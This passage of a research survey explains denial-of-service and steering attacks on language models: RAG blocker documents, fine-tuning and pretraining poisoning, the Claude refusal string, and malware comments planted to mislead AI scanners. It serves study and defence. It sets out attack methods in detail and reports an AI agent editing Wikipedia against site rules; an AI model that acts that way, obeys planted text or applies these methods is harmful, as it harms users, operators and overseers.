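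The attack's success rate on GPT-4o stayed below 16%, and texts that Zhang and colleagues had optimized on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of prompts on it. They suggest that reasoning makes newer models less sensitive to meaningless text, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not by default write out its reasoning before it answers. Lack of access to the weights can't fully explain the gap either, since an attack using only queries blocked 85% of prompts on Llama Guard 3. Another possible explanation is that Llama Guard only has to output a one-word verdict, whereas a chat model has to refuse a question it would otherwise answer. If so, the main risk lies with the small filters that companies put in front of their chat models, however capable those chat models are.

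Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the input, because finely tuned texts often stop working when a few characters change. The other adds optimized text to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the attack's success rate, but not below about 40%, and both made the filter less accurate. With either defence, the filter caught fewer than 30% of truly unsafe prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when there was no attack.

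### Refusal from ten or twenty examples

For the poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version of a GPT model. Like the refusal backdoors in the previous section, these attacks change the model, but they use far fewer examples. Training on ten harmless questions paired with refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless prompts and GPT-4o refuse 2.3%. With a trigger, an ordinary sentence that looks natural in any template, the rates were 77.8% and 12.5%.

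Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor makes the attack much more effective. However, the triggered version used 20 examples and the untriggered version 10, so the results are not directly comparable. In the paper's illustration, the triggered examples come in pairs, a normal answer without the trigger and a refusal with it. If all 20 followed this pattern, both versions contained ten refusals, and the triggered version also had ten normal answers. The trigger may still have helped, since it gives the model one consistent cue to learn, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the larger dataset.

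The results also don't show how often the triggered models refuse prompts without the trigger. Some of the 77.8% could therefore reflect a general increase in refusals, which a developer would notice much sooner than a backdoor.

### Documents that block an answer

The retailer's assistant searches its manuals and reviews before it answers. An embedding model *E* turns each document *d* into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. When a customer asks a question *Q*, the system calculates *E(Q)*, compares it with every *E(d)* and passes the *k* closest documents to the language model.

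Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one bad document among five can be enough to stop the answer. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) They call it a blocker document, and it consists of two parts joined together:

$$
\tilde d=\tilde d_r \,\|\, \tilde d_j .
$$

The part *d̃<sub>r</sub>* gets the document retrieved. Shafran and colleagues copy the target question into it, since no other text resembles the question more closely. This put the blocker among the five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time, and it was never retrieved for any other question in the test. The part *d̃<sub>j</sub>* makes the model decline to answer. An attacker could post a review that opens by asking whether the coffee machine suits a small office and continues with the blocking text.

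Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing that text. The simplest is to insert an instruction to ignore the other documents and give a fixed refusal, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. Another is to ask GPT-4 Turbo for a passage that would make the question unanswerable. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, it wrote that the ownership was complicated and often undisclosed.

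Their own method starts with 50 exclamation marks and uses no instruction or second language model. In each round, it picks a position at random and tries 32 other tokens there. For each version, the attacker updates the document in the database, asks the question and reads the answer. The attacker then starts the next round from the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The final text is gibberish, but it makes the model claim that it lacks information, or that an answer would be harmful or misleading.

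The tests covered six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and two collections, one of Wikipedia pages and one of web pages. A question counted as blocked only if the system answered it before the document was added but not afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a reply was an answer. The optimized gibberish blocked between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the chosen refusal. Direct instructions blocked up to 90%, but under 10% in some settings with Mistral 7B. The passages written by GPT-4 Turbo were the least effective, blocking 1% to 53%.

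This method is hard to carry out. Finding one blocker took 160 rounds on average, so the attacker has to edit the review and question the assistant roughly 5,000 times, and the shop has to index the new wording each time. The attacker also needs to know how the customer will phrase the question. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the questions, the system still retrieved most blockers, but only 2% to 16% of the reworded questions went unanswered. Free conversation with customers is therefore a poorer target than standard questionnaires and built-in queries, which always use the same words.

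Blocker documents made for small models were less effective on newer and larger models of the time, blocking at most 9% of questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Optimizing directly against a commercial model worked better. In tests of ten questions per model, it blocked three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Shafran and colleagues also report that safer models are easier to block. This is plausible because an attacker can exploit a model's tendency to avoid harmful answers. Among the three 7-billion-parameter models they compared on one safety benchmark, Llama 2 had the best toxicity score and was the easiest to block. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the rankings on other safety benchmarks did not match the models' resistance to blocking.

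The gibberish is easy to detect because its average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary retrieved documents. A simple fluency check separates the two almost perfectly, but it does not catch a plain instruction or a fluent passage. Retrieving more documents dilutes the blocker somewhat. Going from three to ten cut its success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B.

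Retraining a model to ignore instructions inside retrieved text had mixed results. One such method, StruQ, mostly weakened direct instructions but often made the gibberish more effective. Another, SecAlign, cut the success rate of the gibberish to 5–20% and that of direct instructions to 10% or less, in tests with 20 questions.

### Triggers broader than one question

Other attacks use a document that is triggered by a word or topic instead of a particular question. In *Phantom* (2024), the trigger is a word such as the name of a car maker. According to Shafran and colleagues, one part of the document makes the system retrieve it for any question containing that word, and another directly instructs the model to give the attacker's answer. A further part, optimized to make the model comply, is often unnecessary when the aim is refusal. The attacker needs the weights of both the embedding model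 and the language model, which rules out attacking many real systems.

An attacker can also use the instruction to cause behavior other than refusal. One of Phantom's goals is to damage reputations, so the attack that makes an assistant refuse to answer questions about a car maker can also make it speak badly of the company. In one experiment, the assistant insulted people who asked what it costs to replace a part in one of the company's cars.

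BadRAG, a related attack, uses a group of words as its trigger. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the group can consist of terms associated with a political party, so that questions about the party's policies activate the attack even if they don't name the party. BadRAG's documents cause refusals by stating that the retrieved material is private. These documents have to outnumber the genuine ones in the search results. Shafran and colleagues tried the approach with a single document and found it completely ineffective.

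*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) combines retrieval with the false positives that Zhang and colleagues exploited. Its attack, MutedRAG, plants simple jailbreak requests in the database. When the search fetches one of them for a customer's harmless question, the planted request triggers the model's safeguards and the customer gets a refusal. Crude, easily detected jailbreaks are ideal because the attacker wants the safeguards to work. One planted text can block many different questions.

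*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack that avoids the thousands of test queries. The attacker never sees the target's search system or language model and cannot probe it repeatedly. Instead, the attacker optimizes the document on other models and relies on different developers' safety training being similar enough for the document to work on the target. Shafran and colleagues found that their blockers transferred poorly between models, but they had optimized each one on a single model and expected that optimizing on several would help.

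*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies "soft failures" rather than open refusals. In a soft failure, the assistant responds politely without answering. The study uses one prompt to request replies that acknowledge the question, stress that sources conflict and send the reader elsewhere. Such a reply about the coffee machine would deny the customer an answer just as effectively as a refusal, and it might also make the machine seem controversial.

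Researchers now use blocker documents as a standard test for retrieval systems. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes all three of Shafran and colleagues' methods. *TrustRAG* (2025) proposes a defence and reports that it protected Llama 3.1 8B against them.

### The string that stopped Claude

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a special string that always triggered a refusal. Its Claude 4 models send answers to an application piece by piece, and separate classifiers can cut an answer off midway if they detect a violation of Anthropic's policies. The application then receives a "refusal" code with no explanation, so its developers have to write a message for the user. The string let them test this without writing a forbidden request.

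The string also worked when someone else supplied it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an outsider could put it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. An attacker didn't have to search for a string, have access to the model's weights or know the customer's question.

A single occurrence of the string could permanently disable a conversation. A chat application normally sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so a string anywhere in that history reaches the classifiers again, and they stop the next answer too. Anthropic's documentation warned that refusals would continue until the application removed the offending turn. An application that stored its conversations and did not remove the turn would fail on every later message, even harmless ones, until someone intervened.

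Early in 2026, people began to share the string. Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that Claude stopped even when someone linked to the documentation page and asked what it was. She expected malware authors to use the string to prevent analysis. The software blogger Aphyr found in his tests that the string had no effect in a web page's ordinary text but worked when he formatted it as code.

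The best-documented incident took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how an AI agent built on Claude had been creating articles against Wikipedia's rules. A volunteer editor put the string on the agent's talk page, and the agent stopped responding. When an editor tried again about a week later, the string had no effect. The agent's operator had apparently changed its code by then.

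*The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by the agent itself, clawtom, describes what happened on the operator's side. Every scheduled session that fetched the talk page stopped without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the operator took away its Wikipedia task. That didn't help, because the string was already in the saved context from earlier sessions. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the context and added code that replaces the string before it reaches the model.

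A silent stop is more dangerous when the model's job is to check something. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes an automated assessment that reads a document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the run ends before any checks, and the record can look like a normal completion. Someone facing an audit could put the string in a footer to avoid the checks.

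According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and the string no longer worked. Anthropic's current documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, no longer includes the string. Genuine refusals still persist until the application resets the conversation, but they now come with a category and an explanation, and developers can have another Claude model retry a refused request. According to the page, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it.

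### Site owners and the word "attack"

Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. Aphyr added it to every page of his blog because he was receiving so much spam written by language models. Anyone who asked Claude about a page would see a notice that Claude's safety filters had flagged the chat. In February, cerement posted the string on a personal site, a few days after it had "made the rounds" (*of agents and refusals*, 2026).

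Aphyr's use of the string meets all three conditions for targeted refusal because the string is a trigger, a request to summarise a blog post is harmless, and he intended the refusal. But he was also withholding his own work, as publishers do with paywalls, which aren't usually considered attacks.

Besides withholding the page, the string ended the whole conversation, including whatever the user had been doing before Claude opened the blog. A user who asked for a comparison of ten blogs could lose the other nine along with Aphyr's. Because this harms people who may never have sent him spam, it is fair to call this part of the effect an attack, even if he meant only to protect the page.

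The Wikipedia case is harder to judge because the agent lacked approval to edit. The editor was enforcing the site's rules, and from Wikipedia's point of view the blocked activity was not harmless. The agent posted a complaint in which it called the string "targeted interference", and Malwarebytes quotes it later describing the string as a prompt injection technique. That description is technically accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the editor was wrong to use the string. Sessions kept failing after the operator had removed the Wikipedia task, which counts against the editor's method. The string had stopped work that Wikipedia had no say over, whereas blocking the account would have stopped only the edits.

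### Text planted to stop malware analysis

Security companies increasingly use language models to inspect suspicious files. The model reads everything in a file, including programmers' comments, which have no effect when the program runs. A malware author can therefore put text meant for the model in a comment without changing what the malware does.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026. In the earliest family, a comment addressed to AI systems claimed that the script only generated prime numbers and needed no analysis. The comment was meant to get a false verdict rather than a refusal. At least four other groups or individuals copied it word for word into their own scripts.

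By mid-2026, some attackers were trying to provoke refusals from AI scanners. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, reported on malicious code that contained text about biological and nuclear weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the same arrangement, with the forbidden text in a comment at the top of the file and the malware below it. If a scanner passes the start of the file to a model without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse before the scanner reaches the malicious code.

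In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a similar comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The comment contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, and the rest of the script downloaded more malware. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

These comments rely on the same kind of false positive as the blocking texts of Zhang and colleagues. The analyst's request is harmless, but the safeguard reacts to a dangerous request in the material. The malware authors only need the model to stop and don't have to hide the text from the user, so they don't need to optimize it carefully.

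In Fetterman's tests, the best methods steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This figure includes false verdicts as well as refusals, so it is only a rough guide to how often planted text makes a model refuse. The text has to remain readable to the model, so an ordinary search can find it, and conventional malware detection still works as before.

Fetterman advises defenders to keep using AI but to treat any text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. A question about nuclear weapons at the top of an installation script is good evidence that something is wrong with it. When an analysis stops anyway, Olejnik recommends recording it as incomplete and sending the file to a tool that doesn't use a language model.

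## Denial of service without refusal: gibberish and endless output

Researchers also use "denial of service" for cases where a trigger makes the model answer in gibberish or keep writing until it reaches a length limit, without ever declining the request. An attacker can plant either behavior with poisoned training data, and in both cases the customer gets no useful answer.

The three failures look different to customers and in the retailer's records. A customer who asks about the coffee machine and gets an apology may take it for shop policy, while one who gets a screen of random characters knows at once that the assistant is broken and will probably tell the shop. With endless output, the customer sees the same words repeated or waits for an answer that never finishes. In the retailer's records, a refusal is a short, fluent reply that costs almost nothing. Gibberish can be of ordinary length,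 but a simple fluency check will flag it. Endless output leads to longer response times and a higher bill.

### Gibberish planted during pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether text planted on the public web could cause a failure that survives a developer's later training. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked Llama Guard.) They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Up to 0.1% of those tokens came from poisoned documents written as chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. An outside attacker would not know how the developer formats conversations, so the researchers wrote the documents in the formats of five other chat models.

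The researchers then turned each model into a chatbot by training it on clean data, first with instruction tuning and then with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

To decide which answers were gibberish, they measured perplexity with a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

$$
\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),
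$$

where *p* is the probability that the measuring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that the average token had a probability below 1%. The stock apology in the AutoPoison experiments scored far lower, so this test would not catch a refusal. It would also miss a word repeated endlessly, because after a few repetitions the next one is easy to predict.

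When prompts contained the trigger, the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of them, even after both stages of clean training. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of clean models. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also planted three other behaviours at the 0.1% rate. Repeating a private prompt and favouring one product or false fact over another survived the later training, but a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers did not. They tested lower rates only with gibberish, so the 0.001% figure does not apply to the other behaviours.

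### Why 250 documents were enough

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly ran the study.

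The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of compute. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

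The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues compared the average perplexity of 300 continuations with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. By the end of training, the increases exceeded 200. Anthropic's published charts show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

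More clean training text did not weaken the attack, probably because ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger and so do little to change the model's learned response to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. As training sets grow, an attacker has more places to plant text without having to plant more of it.

Getting 250 documents into a training set is still much harder than writing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. They multiplied the probabilities that a page accepts comments (3.4%), that text extraction keeps the comment (71.9%) and that the page passes the quality filters (5.5%) to get a success rate of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to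 get 250 documents through.

Gibberish is also unusually easy to remove from training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters remained in 1.2% of poisoned documents, while claims that one brand was better than another remained in 65.3%.

Researchers chose gibberish mainly because, as Anthropic explains, they can measure it directly on a model that is still in pretraining. A model at that stage has not yet learned to decline harmful requests, so testing whether a backdoor switches off safety training would require finishing pretraining and then adding safety training for every model in the study. Researchers could also count how often a model gives a fixed apology during pretraining, but that would show little about how a finished assistant refuses.

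### Does the number carry over to refusal and sentiment?

Souly and colleagues also tested two behaviours besides gibberish, though neither was a refusal or a change of tone. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted in fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. When they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

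They fitted a formula to these results, with *β* poisoned examples among *n* in total:

$$
\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n)=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.
$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives *β* ≈ 32 when *n* is 1,000 and *β* ≈ 37 when *n* is 100,000. The experiments needed 50 to 90 examples, so the formula is better at showing how little *n* matters than at predicting how many examples are needed. That number also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Lowering the learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

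Follow-up work supports the rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it does not support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) trained 161 versions of Qwen3-4B to make hidden calls to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a constant amount of poisoned data was also enough in reinforcement learning.

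The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the number fixed and drew different sets from the same pool. The attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B ranged from 3% to 80%.

The best evidence about refusal is indirect. In the experiments described earlier, ten or twenty fine-tuning examples made GPT-3.5 refuse most harmless prompts, so refusal may need fewer examples than the German backdoor. But those experiments did not vary the amount of clean data, so they cannot show whether those examples' share of the training data matters.

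Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference in small models during pretraining, which is closer to sentiment steering. The token counts here are their reported poisoning rates multiplied by the size of each training set. About 260,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.01% of the data, raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured brand by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000, or 0.001% of the data, raised a 709-million-parameter model's preference by 11.1 points. Here too, the number of poisoned tokens explains the effect much better than their share of the data.

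Most of that preference disappeared after clean instruction tuning, especially in the larger models. At the 0.001% rate, the increase in the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted sentiment steering in finished models. The attack worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion, so size alone can't explain the failures.

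It is also uncertain whether 250 pretraining documents can affect a finished chatbot, because Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish models after realistic chatbot training. They did take models with the German backdoor and train them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for the open model Pythia-6.9B the rate fell almost to zero. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, unlike the general chatbot training in the 2024 study, which the gibberish behaviour survived.

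Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, carried out the full sequence for a different behaviour, in which the model runs a command that downloads the attacker's program. They tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after the later training was 0.0% in all five runs, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 0.1% of the data poisoned (roughly half a million documents), the most effective design reached 92.7% on the largest model.

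Their intermediate results don't fit a constant number of documents well. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% on the 4-billion-parameter one, which had trained on two and a half times as much text. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at the higher rate varied widely, so chance may explain the gap.

### Output that does not end

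A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, first tried simply asking seven models for very long answers, such as a word repeated thousands of times. The models either declined or stopped early, with average lengths below 2,000 tokens. The researchers traced this limit to fine-tuning, which rarely includes longer answers.

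One poisoned example was enough to remove the limit on answer length for requests to repeat something. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's fine-tuning service nine normal examples and one request for repetition, paired with an answer of 16,384 tokens, the longest the model could produce. This cost less than a dollar. Afterwards, GPT-4o answered such requests with 16,384 tokens, however many repetitions the user asked for. A version trained on ten clean examples averaged 489 tokens. Ordinary answers kept their length and quality, so routine testing would not reveal the change. But few customers ask a chatbot to repeat a word thousands of times, so the attacker would have to send those requests.

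An attacker who publishes a finished model can use a hidden trigger instead. Gao and colleagues added a trigger phrase to 1% of the training examples and deleted the end token from their answers. By itself, this barely lengthened the answers of three of the four open models they tested. Replacing the poisoned answers with patterns that have no natural end, such as counting, produced averages of about 3,000 to 9,700 tokens. The strongest version added a term to the training loss for the poisoned examples:

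$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DoS}}=\mathcal{L}_{2}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\text{end}).
$$

Here *L*<sub>2</sub> is the ordinary loss, and *p<sub>i</sub>*(end) is the probability of the end token at position *i* of *K*. Minimizing the new term makes the end token unlikely at every position, so the model tends to keep generating text. Answers averaged between 13,658 and 16,384 tokens with the trigger, compared with at most 164 without it.

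The same method can trap agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. Gao and colleagues trained some to write programs that never finish and others to keep trying to buy a product whose purchase button didn't work. When the trigger was present, these attacks succeeded in at least 90% of tests.

A model runs its whole network again for every token it writes, so computing time and energy grow roughly in line with the length of the answer. In the repetition test, the poisoned GPT-4o wrote about 34 times as many tokens as the clean version, and the operator has to pay for all of them. A planted refusal, by contrast, does not raise the operator's bill. If an apology of 20 tokens replaces an answer of 320, the operator saves most of the computing that the answer would have taken.

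Operators can limit the damage by capping the length of answers, but reasoning models need room to work through a problem before they answer. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) exploited this need by planting a trigger that made such models reason at unnecessary length. On a set of competition maths problems, the reasoning grew more than 17-fold while the final answers stayed consistent. The attack required poisoning 10% to 40% of the fine-tuning data, far more than the 1% in the hidden-trigger attack. *BadReasoner* (2025) planted a trigger whose strength controls the amount of extra reasoning. If an application hides the reasoning, the user sees a good answer that arrives late, and the cost of the extra reasoning is visible only to the operator.

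| Failure | Visibility to the user | Cost to the operator | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Visible, but easy to mistake for policy | Less than a normal answer | Moderate, since refusals vary in wording |
| Gibberish | Obvious | About the same as a normal answer of equal length | Easy with perplexity, even during pretraining |
| Endless output | Obvious in an answer, but only a delay if the reasoning is hidden | Many times a normal answer, up to the length limit | Very easy, by counting tokens |

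## Sentiment steering: changing a tone and changing an attitude

Sentiment steering leaves the customer with a usable answer, unlike attacks that cause refusals, gibberish or endless output. Researchers have used the name for attacks that differ in both their triggers and what they change. The table gives an invented example of each kind from the retailer's business.

| Attack | Trigger | What changes | Example |
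|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | A word in the text | The verdict of a sentiment classifier | The retailer sorts reviews automatically, and a furious review containing the planted word lands among the satisfied ones. |
| Tone steering | A word or phrase unrelated to the subject | The tone of any answer | A customer happens to use the planted word when asking how to clean a toaster, and gets correct advice with an insult. |
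| Topic steering | A topic | The attitude to that topic | Whenever customers ask about repairing appliances at home, the assistant dwells on danger and expense. |
| Entity steering | A named person, organisation or country | The attitude to that entity | Whenever customers ask about one manufacturer, the assistant brings up leaks and noise. |

Label flipping doesn't count as sentiment steering here because a classifier doesn't write open-ended answers. It is also much easier. In tests by Li and colleagues, who include label flipping only for comparison, five triggers made chat models give the attacker's label to 87.5–100% of sentences. Without a trigger, the rate was 48–63%, probably because it is the correct label for about half of the sentences.

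Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, explain why the difference matters. A sentence usually has one correct sentiment label, so anyone who reads it can see that a flipped label is wrong. But a summary or an opinion can be written in many acceptable ways, so an attacker can choose the version that suits them without making the model perform its task badly.

Success at one kind of steering does not predict success at another. Tone steering worked on 5% to 85% of prompts across the six open models in *ToxScreen*, and entity steering worked on 55% to 100%. The two models that tone steering failed on were among the easiest to turn against a named person.

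### Spinning a summary

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov worked with models that summarize, translate or continue a text. They wanted a summarizer to summarize every article accurately, and also positively whenever the article mentions a chosen name. They call this hidden second goal a "meta-task". The attack succeeds if the output passes a test, such as being rated positive by a sentiment classifier. Many different outputs can pass, whereas an ordinary backdoor has to produce the attacker's chosen text.

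The main obstacle in 2021 was training data. The attacker would have needed thousands of positive summaries of articles that mention the name, and could not have a model write them, because such a model was exactly what the attack was meant to create. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore let an existing sentiment classifier grade the summarizer during training:

1. The summarizer reads an article containing the trigger. For each position in the summary, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability.
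2. Instead of picking one word, the attacker takes the classifier's internal representations of all the words and averages them, weighted by those probabilities. The result is a "pseudo-word", a blend that corresponds to no real word.
3. The classifier reads the sequence of pseudo-words and estimates its sentiment. Training then adjusts the summarizer toward the desired verdict and leaves the classifier unchanged.

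The blending is necessary because training works by calculating how a tiny change in the weights would alter the verdict. Picking a word is an abrupt choice that blocks this calculation, whereas an average changes smoothly. If *θ(x)* stands for the summarizer's raw scores, σ for the function that turns scores into probabilities, *W* for the classifier's table of word representations and φ for the rest of the classifier, the verdict is

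$$
\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x))\,W\big).
$$

The complete training loss has four parts:

$$
\ell=\alpha L_{\text{main}}(x,y)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}(x^*,z)+\frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{main}}(x^*,\tilde y)+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{meta}}(x,\bar z)\Big].
$$

*x* is an article without the trigger and *y* is its normal summary. The attacker creates *x\** and *ỹ* by choosing a name that occurs in both the article and the summary and replacing it with the trigger. The desired sentiment is *z*, and *z̄* is its opposite. The terms outside the square brackets train the model to summarize normally without the trigger and to express the desired sentiment with it. The terms inside keep triggered summaries accurate and stop the sentiment from spreading to other articles. The weight α balances accuracy against sentiment, and *c* reduces the influence of the bracketed terms.

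Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on BBC news articles with BART, a summarizer with 140 million parameters. The share of summaries that the classifier rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% with the trigger and was 40.3% without it. A standard score for word overlap with human summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Negative spin raised the share of negative summaries by 14.8 points, to 73.6%. The attack failed on some articles because the events they report can't be summarized both accurately and positively.

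The effect was larger on GPT-2, a small text generator, where the share of positive continuations rose from 48.3% to 94.4%. But the steering is obvious in the samples, which repeatedly use the word "fantastic", often where it makes little sense.

The attack also changed some models' outputs when the trigger was absent. The share of positive outputs fell from 48.3% to 34.8% for GPT-2 and from 83.6% to 44.3% for a model trained to summarize patents. The last term of the loss probably explains this, since it pushes ordinary outputs toward the opposite sentiment instead of holding them steady. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would have to weaken that term or compare ordinary outputs with those of the original model.

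Fifteen other triggers, including company names, famous people and invented names, raised the positive share by 8 to 30 points. Most gains were near 10 or 28 points, with no clear connection to how common the name was. Invented names gained 22 to 28 points, so the attack can work even when the model has read nothing about its target.

This early attack falls between tone steering and entity steering. Its trigger is a name, but the classifier scored the whole summary, not its treatment of that name. For an article about a lion that had escaped from a park, the positive model wrote of "a badass lion". This praises the lion and would not improve a reader's opinion of the person or company whose name triggered it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov leave the question of whether people find such text believable or persuasive to later user studies.

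They also showed how the attack could reach someone else's model through its training data. They used the altered summarizer to write positive summaries, kept the 79,960 that were both accurate and positive enough, and added them to the original 204,045 training examples. A clean model trained on the mixture reached 53.7% positive with the trigger, about half of the original gain. But the poisoned examples made up 28% of the data, far more than most outsiders could contribute.

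### Virtual prompt injection

By 2023, chatbots could write slanted text on request, so an attacker no longer needed a classifier or control over training. Yan and colleagues used this ability to plant an attitude in a model with a few hundred ordinary-looking examples. The model then behaves as though someone had added an instruction to the user's question.

Let *X<sub>t</sub>* be the set of questions that fit the trigger and *p* the unseen instruction, which they call the virtual prompt. The attacked model *M* should then satisfy

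$$
M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x\oplus p & \text{if } x\in X_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

where ⊕ joins two texts. Nobody can list every question about a subject, so the attacker describes *X<sub>t</sub>* in words, for example as "discussing Joe Biden". The instruction *p* asks for a subtly more negative (or positive) attitude to that subject where appropriate.

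Yan and colleagues produced the poisoned data in four steps:

1. They asked ChatGPT to write many different questions and tasks about the subject.
2. They added the virtual prompt to each one and had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, answer it.
3. They deleted the virtual prompt and kept the original question with the slanted answer.
4. They replaced some of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca training set with these pairs.

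The training data contains neither the description of the trigger nor the instruction, so the model has to learn from the examples that questions about this subject get a certain kind of answer.

The main experiments used 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data, to attack Alpaca 7B, a model built on Meta's first Llama. For each subject, the researchers asked 200 new open-ended questions and had ChatGPT label each answer's attitude to the subject. The table gives the percentage of negative answers.

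| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, no attack | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Alpaca 7B, openly told to be negative | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Alpaca 7B, slanted answers to unrelated questions | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B, virtual prompt injection | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |

A clean control, trained on the same questions with normal answers, gave negative answers 0.5%, 4.0% and 8.5% of the time, so extra training on a subject does not produce the hostility by itself.

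The poisoned model was more negative than the same model given an explicit instruction, even though the attack only imitates such an instruction. This is because Alpaca 7B was poor at following instructions about tone. The poisoned examples came from a stronger model that was better at it. Alpaca learned to copy them and ended up about as negative as the stronger model.

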